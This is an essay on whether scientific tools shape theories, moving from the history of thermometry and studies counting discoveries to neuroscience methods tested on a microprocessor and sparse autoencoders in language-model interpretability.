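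His formula contains a theory. It assumes that mixing neither creates nor destroys heat, and that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, whether it is cold or hot. Dalton rejected the second assumption in 1808 and said that until someone settled the question, there was little use in mixing hot and cold water to find the true mean.

Most investigators then thought of heat as a fluid, caloric. Dalton followed William Irvine, who compared a body to a bucket, with caloric as the liquid, temperature as its level and heat capacity as the bucket's width. When hot and cold water mix, their total volume shrinks slightly. Dalton inferred that the heat capacity shrinks too, which would raise the level and make the mixture hotter than De Luc had calculated. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy held a different version of the theory, in which some caloric combines chemically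 with matter and has no effect on a thermometer. He concluded that the mixture must be colder than De Luc had calculated.

If Dalton was right, mercury was a worse thermometer than De Luc believed, and if Haüy was right, it might have been a better one. Deciding between them required measuring how much heat water absorbs per degree at various temperatures, using an already trusted thermometer. Later measurements showed that this amount varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was a good one, though he had no way to show it.

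A more developed theory did not help as much as one might expect. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to argue for thermometers filled with air. He took the particles of a gas to repel one another because each holds an amount c of free caloric, and derived two equations for a gas of density ρ:

P = K₁ρ²c²

T = K₂ρc²

Here P is pressure, T is temperature and the Ks are constants. Dividing one equation by the other removes c and leaves P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Since density falls as volume rises, the volume of a gas at constant pressure must be proportional to its temperature. This is very nearly right for air. But caloric doesn't exist, and anyone who doubted that it did had no reason to accept the proof.

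### Regnault's comparisons

Henri Victor Regnault, working in Paris in the 1840s, looked for a test that didn't depend on theories of heat. A type of thermometer can't be accurate, he reasoned, if thermometers of that type disagree with one another. He called this requirement comparability. In his 1847 results, mercury failed it, because different kinds of glass expand differently:

| Mercury thermometer made of | Reading when air shows 150 | Reading when air shows 250 | Reading when air shows 350 |
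|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 150.40 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 149.80 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 150.30 | 251.85 | – |
| Swedish glass | 150.15 | 251.44 | – |

He then took two air thermometers, filled one with denser air than the other, and compared them up to about 340°C. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. But at about 320°C, a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost three degrees lower than one filled with air. Regnault decided to use only air for temperatures above 100°C.

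Regnault needed very little theory for this. His main assumption was that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Nobody could prove it by experiment, because anyone who got two different readings would blame the thermometers. Although he had just discredited mercury, Regnault also used a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. This was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that a small error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and the air thermometers still had to agree with each other at the end.

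Regnault's independence from theory limited what his test could show. It could rule out a bad type of thermometer, but it couldn't show that a consistent one measured true temperature, just as two clocks from one factory can agree perfectly and both run slow. If two types had each passed but disagreed with each other, his test couldn't have settled which was right.

### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked in Regnault's laboratory and admired his measurements, but he disliked a scale that depended on the behaviour of one substance. He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued that the most efficient possible engine working between two temperatures does the same amount of work with a given amount of heat, whatever substance drives it. Thomson saw in 1848 that he could therefore define temperature by the work such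 an engine does.

Carnot believed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill. James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that an engine converts some of its heat into work, and he had to revise his definition. In the version that he and Joule published in 1854, two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one and gives up at the other:

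T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Suppose such an engine takes in 373 units of heat at the temperature of boiling water, does 100 units of work and gives up 273 units of heat at the temperature of melting ice. The ratio of the two temperatures is then defined as 373 to 273, without reference to mercury or air. If we set the difference between them at 100 degrees, ice melts at 273 and water boils at 373.

Thomson's absolute temperature scale is the best evidence for Kuhn in the history of thermometry, because Thomson could not have stated what he wanted to measure without a theory of heat engines and, eventually, the conservation of energy. But the scale came late and relied on earlier thermometer measurements. Thomson worked out his first version from Regnault's data on steam.

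He also couldn't read his new scale directly, since nobody can build an ideal engine. Instead, he and Joule forced air through a porous plug and measured how much it cooled. An ideal gas wouldn't cool at all, and a thermometer filled with it would match the absolute scale exactly. Air cooled by about a quarter of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure it lost. They used this to calculate how much an ordinary air thermometer differs from the absolute scale. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, the difference was a small fraction of a degree.

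They measured the cooling with mercury thermometers, so they were using the old instruments to correct the old scale. This reasoning is circular, but the resulting error is small. If the correction is a tenth of a degree and the thermometer used to determine it is off by 1%, the correction will be wrong by a thousandth of a degree.

### Chang's answer and its limits

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is crude, use it to build a better instrument or theory, and then use that to correct the original standard. In his account nobody needs a secure foundation, and neither theory nor measurement has to come first. People could therefore measure temperature before they had a good theory of it, though they always had to assume something. Kuhn was right that they needed theory, but for a long time a modest and partly false one was enough. The psychologists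 who want theory before testing could cite Thomson as a model, while their critics who want sound measures first could cite Regnault.

The method works only if the crude standard is roughly right to begin with. If the warmth people feel had been unrelated to temperature, they could not have chosen a sensible thermoscope. The corrections are also not guaranteed to converge, or to converge on the truth.

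Measurements of extreme cold illustrate the last point. A mercury thermometer doesn't work near mercury's freezing point. In Siberia in the 1730s, the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120°F because, as Chang explains, the mercury had frozen and shrunk. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, a pair of joined metals that produces a current when one junction is warmer than the other. The NYU notes give his result as −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of it, and he had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer at a lower temperature. Chang is impressed by how well these methods supported one another. But the modern figure is −38.8°C, so Pouillet's result was off by 1.7°C, more than the difference between the thermocouple and the alcohol thermometers.

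### Did thermometers supply any concepts?

Besides supplying data, thermometers helped to create one of the central distinctions in the theory of heat, the one between heat and temperature. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room, but a thermometer gives the same reading on both. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black said that people had learned from thermometers that heat spreads between objects until their temperatures are equal. In the early 1760s he hung up two similar flasks, one holding ice-cold water and the other an equal weight of ice. The water warmed by 7°F in half an hour, while the ice took 21 half-hours to melt and reach the same temperature. If heat entered both flasks at the same steady rate, the ice had received 21 × 7 = 147 degrees' worth, but its temperature had risen by only about 8 degrees. The other 139 had gone into melting it. Black called this latent heat, meaning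 heat that does not show on a thermometer, and he could hardly have defined it without one.

The thermometer did more here than supply numbers, but this differs from what Gigerenzer says happened in psychology. Tanner attributed a statistician's procedure to the listener, whereas Black did not attribute a thermometer's workings to ice. Ice absorbs heat as it melts, whatever anyone uses to measure it. Black needed the distinction to explain the phenomena, and the thermometer made it possible to notice. Irvine's bucket looks more like a borrowing, since its rising level resembles the column in a thermometer, but the bucket resembles a jug filling under a tap just as closely.

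Absolute zero is a better candidate. Air at constant pressure loses about 1/273 of the volume it has at 0°C for each degree it cools, so a straight line through the readings reaches zero volume at −273°C, although real air would turn liquid first. The idea of a lowest temperature therefore seems to have come from extending the instrument's scale. But it could also be reached another way, since Irvine's followers believed in an absolute zero at which a body would contain no caloric.

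Thomson took the concepts behind his scale from the steam engine, which was not a tool for processing data. The concepts in the later theory that heat is the motion of molecules came mostly from mechanics. Quetelet, whom Maxwell had read, had some influence on the statistical part of that theory, so the astronomers' error curve is the tool most likely to have shaped the concepts of the theory of heat.

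### Counting discoveries

Several people have tried to estimate how often tools lead in science as a whole. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they usually do. In a talk that Rickard excerpts, he complained that Kuhn had written almost entirely about concepts and had taken quantum mechanics as his only model of a revolution. Dyson counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years and, besides quantum mechanics, six driven by concepts, which he linked with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein.

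Dyson was a little unfair to Kuhn, who also discussed the discovery of X-rays and said that it changed physicists' techniques rather than their theories. Dyson's count is also informal and depends on what one calls a revolution. His explanation of how concepts and tools differ is more useful. *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century* quotes him as saying that concepts explain old things in new ways, while the effect of a new tool is "to discover new things that have to be explained". On that description, scientists still have to find the concepts that explain what a new tool reveals.

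The economist Alexander Krauss made a more systematic count for *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). He collected 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the greatest scientists or discoveries. He checked each one's main publication to see whether the researchers had observed something, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis or used a "sophisticated" method or instrument. Observation played a part in 94% of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81% and experiment in 75%. Only 71% combined all three, as textbook accounts of the scientific method require. Every Nobel Prize discovery involved a sophisticated method or instrument.

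That last figure is less striking than it looks, because Krauss counts mathematics as a sophisticated method. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observation or experiment, but Krauss still counts it as a discovery made with a tool. It is hard to think of a modern theory that this definition would exclude.

Krauss has since made stronger claims. His 2026 book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, attributes all of the more than 750 major discoveries to new methods or instruments, according to its publisher's description. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), he traces more than 350 fields to new tools. About a quarter of those fields, such as laser physics and econometrics, are the study of a method. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) reports that about one in six major discoveries involved a lucky accident, and argues that these accidents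 usually followed the first use of a new instrument.

Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026) comes closest to Gigerenzer's question. It classifies 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries as methods or tools, and examines the ten that later prize-winners used most. Their inventors had generally run into the limits of an earlier instrument. Theodor Svedberg, for example, built the ultracentrifuge because he could learn too little about small particles with the ultramicroscope. Krauss takes this as evidence against the idea that theories play the central role in driving science. But a tool may depend on theory whatever its inventor's motive. The maser, the forerunner of the laser and another of the ten, uses an effect that Einstein had predicted in 1917. Krauss also writes that tools shape the theories scientists can formulate, but he did not classify where the theories' concepts came from.

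Tools have become a larger part of what scientists publish. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a classifier on more than three million articles and found that the share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The sharpest rise came around 1990, as computers spread through laboratories. They acknowledge that the classifier may mislabel some papers, such as theoretical papers that introduce a statistical model, where the tool and the theory are hardest to separate.

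In a smaller study, *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler (2025) used the official reasons for the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 to examine whether observation or theory came first. Some years had two reasons, making 71 in total, of which 27 were for instruments or techniques and 33 were for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property of one. In 19 of the 33 discoveries, researchers observed the thing before they understood it. They had predicted the other 14, including the Higgs boson, which was predicted in the 1960s and detected in 2012. The predictions took a median of 38 years to confirm, while the observations that came first took a median of one year to explain. By this measure, observation leads slightly more often than theory, which is roughly the alternation that Millikan described.

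Even when a discovery is a surprise, the concepts that explain it can come from somewhere other than the instrument. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave signal from every part of the sky. Schindler counts it among the surprises because they weren't looking for it. Their antenna made the discovery possible, but the idea that the signal was left over from a hot early universe came from cosmologists, who had been developing the big bang theory since the 1940s. A coder who followed Krauss's rules would record an instrument for Penzias and Wilson and a statistical method for Tanner and Swets. The two entries would look alike, although only Tanner and Swets took their theory's concepts from the tool.

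## Brain-research methods tried on a microprocessor

Regnault could check thermometers only against one another, because he had no other access to the true temperature. Neuroscientists similarly can't check their methods' results against a known account of how the brain works. They can do so with a computer chip, because people designed it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a well-understood chip as if it were a brain.

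Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several 6502s in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches. They used this wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment.

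Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on a circuit that takes the numbers from small stores called registers and returns the sum. That circuit consists of smaller ones that add single binary digits, and these consist of logic gates made from a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this account.

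### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what goes wrong when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. The fault made no difference for 1,565 of the transistors. It stopped all three games for 1,560, two games for 200, and only one game for 186.

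The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders. They can't be specific to any of the games, because the chip was on sale in the Apple I before any of the games existed. A fault in one transistor might stop only the game that happened to need its circuit before showing its first picture, and testing a fourth game would give a different list of transistors. Someone who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that it contains *Donkey Kong* cells and *Space Invaders* cells.

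*Donkey Kong* doesn't start without those transistors, but it is a mistake to conclude that their function is to run that game. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the experiment if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. They add that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation.

### Tuning curves

A neuron in the visual part of the brain may fire fastest when an animal sees a vertical line. Researchers plot the firing rate against the line's angle and call the result a tuning curve. For the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed.

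A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some of their tuning curves had a single peak, like those of many neurons, and others were more complicated. None of the five transistors whose curves Jonas and Kording published has any direct connection with the brightness of the pixel, even though the tuning suggests that they represent brightness or help to calculate it. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably reflects different stages of the game. If the screen is mostly dark while the chip sets up the game, for example, any transistor that is busy during the set-up will appear tuned to darkness.

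### Six components from 3,510 transistors

Researchers who record many neurons at once often look for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the activity. This is called dimensionality reduction, and it resembles factor analysis. Jonas and Kording used a version in which the activity of transistor i at time t is approximately

xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t).

Each h is a pattern over time that all the transistors share, and each w is the weight of that pattern in one transistor's activity. None of these numbers may be negative. The program finds the values that fit best, which reduces 3,510 numbers at each moment to six.

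They then compared the six patterns with 25 signals they knew to be important in the chip. One pattern closely followed the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the circuits in step. Another followed the clock half a cycle later, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. A neuroscientist might conclude that the chip keeps time in two phases and alternates between reading and writing.

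That theory is true and is the best result of the experiment, but it is shallow because it leaves out instructions, registers and adding. Jonas and Kording needed their list of known signals to interpret the patterns at all, and nobody has such a list for the brain. They also chose the number six by hand because it gave the patterns that were easiest to interpret, although the chip doesn't have six main parts.

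Other methods also gave mixed results. Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict another region's future activity, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moves.

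These results fit Gigerenzer's argument that tools shape theories. Disabling parts one at a time shows which games each part stops, which is easy to read as evidence that each part has a specialised function. A tuning curve relates one transistor to one property of the picture, whether or not the chip is organised that way. Historians usually have to argue that such features came from the method and not from the subject, but here the wiring diagram shows that they did. Jonas and Kording never believed these theories, however. Their experiment shows what the methods can suggest to someone who takes the results at face value, and most neuroscientists also have other evidence about what they are studying.

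### Is a chip a fair test?

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, objected in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* that chips and brains are entirely different kinds of computer. Engineers can reverse-engineer a chip with a logic analyser, which records digital signals, but that instrument would fail completely on a brain. He saw no reason why methods for studying brains should work on a chip.

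Jonas and Kording had already argued that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It does nothing at random, and the experimenter can reach every part. This argument deals well with size and noise, but it doesn't fully answer Sejnowski, because a method may depend on a property of brains that chips lack. For instance, if neighbouring neurons do similar work, averaging over a region makes more sense in a brain than in a chip.

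Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers a test system closer to the brain than a microprocessor is. The units of an artificial network add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the network learns its task instead of following a design. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. Lindsay counts this as an advantage because people who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it. She proposes using the method to form a hypothesis about the network and then testing it with a new experiment. Researchers have also checked interpretability tools on untrained networks with random weights.

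Another objection is that Jonas and Kording worked at the wrong scale, since an engineer would explain a chip by working out what each module does with its inputs, not by going one transistor at a time. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how this might succeed with the chip, but points out that we don't know what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a comparable hierarchy. The objection is right about the chip, but it relies on already knowing where the modules begin and end. Jonas and Kording also doubt that larger lesions would have helped much. Disabling the whole graphics chip would show that graphics depend on it, but not how it produces them.

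### Better hypotheses

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, think the experiment failed because it tested no hypothesis about what the chip was doing. In their view, ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour, and a complete recording of a real game would have been no better without an idea of what to look for. An engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study how the game's figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip makes these things happen.

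Krakauer's group support this theory-first conclusion with the example of the barn owl, which can locate a mouse in the dark by sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts on the way to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together. The cell that responds then shows where the sound came from. Physiologists later found much of this arrangement in the owl, and Krakauer's group doubt that the physiologists would have understood the anatomy without Jeffress's idea.

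The same example shows that a theory of behaviour does not specify the neural mechanism behind it. Gerbils locate sounds from the same kind of cue but use a different mechanism, and researchers had to study the gerbils' neurons to discover this.

Jonas and Kording partly agree with their critics. They write that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. But this knowledge came from the engineers who put the adders there. They suggest that if the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but otherwise the guessing may never end. They ask for better experiments and methods of analysis as well as better theories.

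### Bickle's case for tools

The philosopher John Bickle draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of neuroscience. In *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, Bickle (2016) argues that the field's revolutions over the previous 60 years depended "exclusively on the development of new experimental tools". He lists electrodes that record single neurons, genetic engineering in mammals, brain imaging and optogenetics. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, often from algae, and switch those neurons on or off with light.

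His most striking example comes from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory. In 2013 researchers there put mice in a harmless cage and made the neurons that were most active at the time sensitive to light. They then used light to switch these neurons on while shocking the mice in a different cage. When the mice returned to the harmless cage, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. Before optogenetics, nobody could reliably reactivate the cells involved in a particular memory.

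The Brains Blog's *The Tools of Neuroscience Experiment* (2022) introduces a book of the same name on how neuroscientists develop tools and how the tools shape their categories. In *Putting Theory in its Place*, Bickle summarises his chapter's stronger claim that theories depend on tools, and that tools come from tinkering that no theory guides. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel wanted to record from single cells in the visual cortex for hours, but fine glass electrodes bent or broke. He switched to metal and learned how to sharpen it by trial and error.

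Bickle's other case is the patch clamp, which Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann developed in the 1970s. They pressed a fine glass pipette against a neuron's membrane to measure the current through a single channel, a few trillionths of an ampere. The method needs an extremely tight seal between the glass and the membrane. According to Bickle, they tried for four years to improve the seal using theory and failed, then discovered by luck how to make it.

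These stories are good evidence about how people make tools work, but they don't explain why anyone wanted the tools. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had already explained nerve impulses by changes in how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane, so physiologists had a theoretical reason to measure currents through small pieces of membrane.

### What the critics answer

In *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, Parker (2018) replies that tools have played only a minor part in neuroscience's changes of theory. In the late nineteenth century, a stain invented by Camillo Golgi let anatomists see nerve cells clearly. Golgi concluded that the nervous system is one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and concluded that it consists of separate cells. Cajal was right, and Parker credits his success to the idea of studying simpler and younger nervous systems rather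 than to the stain.

Parker also quotes users of optogenetics, including Edward Boyden, who helped develop it and wrote that it had produced "no major paradigm shift" and had mainly made circuits easier to study. Parker and Bickle disagree partly over the word "revolution". Parker follows Kuhn in reserving it for a change of concepts, while Bickle uses it for anything that transforms what researchers can do, so both can be right about optogenetics.

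Colaço and Robins (2023) argue in *Why have “revolutionary” tools found purchase in memory science?* that theory guides the uptake of a tool, though they accept that it may contribute little to the tool's development. Karl Deisseroth, a psychiatrist whose laboratory developed optogenetics, hoped to understand mental illness. Memory researchers adopted optogenetics because they already thought of a memory as something the brain encodes, stores and later retrieves, and they wanted to reach the stored trace directly. Researchers who think memory is mainly for imagining or predicting events don't use optogenetics to look for individual memories, presumably because they don't expect to find any.

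They also find theory in Bickle's own account of genetic engineering, where the hypothesis came before the tool and was the reason for using it. The hypothesis was that memory depends on long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons. A drug that blocked potentiation made rats worse at finding a hidden platform in a pool, but the drug might have disturbed the brain in other ways. In 1992 Alcino Silva and colleagues published studies of mice that lacked the gene for one protein. Ordinary signals between their neurons were normal, but potentiation was mostly absent and the mice had trouble finding the platform.

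New tools haven't removed the difficulty that Jonas and Kording faced when they disabled transistors. Bickle cites a study in which Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly switching a circuit on or off can disturb circuits further along. The animal's behaviour may then change even if the circuit under study isn't normally responsible for it.

Even if Bickle is right, he supports only part of what Gigerenzer claims. Optogenetics gave memory researchers new data, but they already had the idea of a stored trace, and nobody used the tool as a model of how memory works. Hubel's electrode fits Gigerenzer's claim better. It records one cell at a time, and for decades neuroscientists described brain areas by what their individual cells respond to. Lindsay thinks this old limitation still narrows how researchers analyse their data. In artificial networks, sharply tuned units mattered much less for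 performance than the emphasis on tuning would suggest, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. But long before Hubel made his electrode, Cajal had argued that the nervous system is made of separate cells, so researchers also had a theoretical reason to record from one cell at a time.

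## Sparse autoencoders and the idea that networks compute with features

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Researchers can record every number inside one, as Jonas and Kording could with their chip, but no engineer chose those numbers and nobody has a wiring diagram that explains them. One popular tool for interpreting them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few items in a large learned dictionary. Its users hope that these items match the features the language model computes with. The best-known statement of this theory of features appeared a year before the best-known autoencoders, which at first seems to support the theory-first view.

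### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers. In a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model, each layer produces a list of 2,304 numbers, called its activation, for every word or piece of a word. An activation fixes a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper.

In many layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and it would be convenient if every neuron stood for one property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that recognises images, and gave seven kinds of evidence that some of its neurons respond to curves. In one test, a circuit with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. But another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network also had a neuron that detected cars from their wheels and windows, and in the next layer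 this information was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The paper called this superposition, and suggested that it leaves more neurons free for other uses.

They proposed that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may be a single neuron but may also be a mixture of many. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a well-known example from lists of numbers that represent words. If you take the list for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", you get roughly the list for "queen". This works if the step from male to female is the same arrow wherever it starts. An activation x is then a sum,

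x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is the direction of a feature and each a says how strongly that feature is present. Most of the a's are zero, because most features have nothing to do with the word in hand.

### Three features in two dimensions

A plane can contain only two directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, so the features interfere with one another a little.

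Suppose a layer has only two numbers and stores three features as arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's arrow. Each arrow extends 1 along itself and −0.5 along each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

| Active features | Readings | Readings with negatives cut off |
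|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes back exactly. Two active features come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement is useful only if features are sparse, meaning seldom active. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, 99% of the inputs with any active feature have only one. Large networks also benefit because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

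Elhage's group trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the features, Wᵀ reads them back, b is a set of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the network had to store five features in two numbers and the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also gives its neighbours a reading of about 0.31. The network removed these false readings by making b slightly negative. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never gave a net benefit.

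Elhage's group built the data out of sparse features, so the experiment shows that networks can use superposition when their data has that structure. They limited their claim accordingly, writing that the hypothesis was true in certain toy models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

With a real language model, a researcher has the activations but doesn't know the features. The researcher uses a sparse autoencoder to look for both their directions and amounts.

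1. The encoder computes an amount zⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) for each item j in the dictionary. The dictionary is usually many times longer than the activation. For the 2,304 numbers in Gemma, it might have 73,728 items.
2. The decoder multiplies each item's direction dⱼ by its amount and adds the results to a constant, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

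loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using the dictionary, weighted by λ. After training, a researcher collects the texts that most activate an item and looks for what they have in common, such as Arabic script or citations in scientific papers. When there are tens of thousands of items, another language model usually writes the labels.

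Anyone who reads the results as the network's own features makes several assumptions:

- The activation is a sum of separate contributions.
- Each contribution is a fixed direction multiplied by an amount that is never negative.
- Only a few contributions are present at once.
- Each direction has one meaning, which a person can recognise without looking at the rest of the network.

The first three are in the equations. The last is in the labelling.

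The penalty can also produce items that match no feature of the network. Suppose the first of the three arrows stands for "red" and the second for "triangle". For a red triangle, a dictionary of the three true features must use two items at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. But the two arrows add up to a single arrow of length 1, so a dictionary with a spare item pointing that way can rebuild the activation just as well with a penalty of λ. If red triangles are common in the data, training will favour an item for "red triangle", although the network has no such feature.

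### Whether the theory or the tool came first

Sparse coding, the method behind the autoencoder, came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field represented natural images using only a few items at a time from a learned dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that this could explain which patterns make simple cells in the visual cortex fire. In the title of their next paper, Olshausen and Field asked whether the visual cortex uses the same strategy. So sparse coding was already a theory of how a brain represents things, as well as a way to analyse images.

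The superposition hypothesis followed in 2022. Autoencoders for language models came in 2023, in a study from Anthropic and in an independent group's *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Elhage's group had already described the step from the hypothesis to the autoencoders. One of their three ways of dealing with superposition was to find the directions after training, which they called a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Judging by these dates, the theory led people to the tool, which counts against Gigerenzer.

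Elhage's group trace the idea of superposition in artificial networks to Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the list of numbers for a word with several meanings is a sum of the lists for each meaning. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as an example of sparse dictionary learning, so the idea and the method appeared together there. In 2021 Olshausen himself, with Yun, Chen and LeCun, applied dictionary learning to a language model and described its representations as a "linear superposition" of factors. Elhage's group also noted that their 2022 toy model was a kind of autoencoder. It compresses many sparse features into a few numbers, while a sparse autoencoder expands a few numbers into many sparse items.

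The equation for superposition is the same one that sparse coding assumes for its data. Tanner's observer matched the Neyman-Pearson test in a similar way, but the case that a tool shaped the theory is weaker here. Olah's group noticed the car feature among the dog neurons by examining individual neurons and their connections, and sparse coding was not their everyday method. There was also a reason to expect features to be directions, regardless of the method of analysis, because networks mostly multiply and add, and a later layer can read a direction with a single weighted sum.

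Researchers probably began with neurons they found puzzling, used familiar mathematics to explain them, and then adopted the autoencoder because it was based on the same mathematics. The autoencoder therefore influenced the theory only after it had been proposed. In 2022 Elhage's group offered three working definitions of a feature and warned against settling on one too early. Once autoencoders were in wide use, researchers commonly called any item in the dictionary a feature, which in practice made the tool's output the definition. Failures also became easy to explain. If a model could recall a fact for which the dictionary had no item, researchers could conclude that they needed a bigger dictionary. By 2024 Anthropic had trained one with 34 million items and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

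### What different autoencoders can find

Hindupur's group showed mathematically that each version of the sparse autoencoder can isolate only concepts arranged in a particular way, whereas different versions of a neutral instrument should find much the same features. They compared three common designs and then built a fourth, SpaDE.

| Design | When an item switches on | What it assumes about concepts |
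|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its reading is above zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | Its reading is above a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | Its reading is among the k largest | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of items |
| SpaDE | The activation is close to the item's prototype | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

A flat boundary can fail to separate one category from the others, even in a simple case. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large objects by the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No single cut-off picks out the medium objects, because an item that switches on above 1.5 also responds to large objects, and one that switches on below 2.5 also responds to small ones.

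Hindupur's group first tried the four designs on artificial clusters of points in a plane. Only some of the clusters could be separated from the rest by a straight line. They scored each item with F1, which is 1 if the item switches on for every example of a concept and for nothing else. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one.

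A second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK uses the same number of dictionary items, k, for every input, and it reproduced 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. With k set to 20, it would reproduce the two simplest clusters well and the other three poorly, and a researcher could not tell from the dictionary which clusters it had reproduced well.

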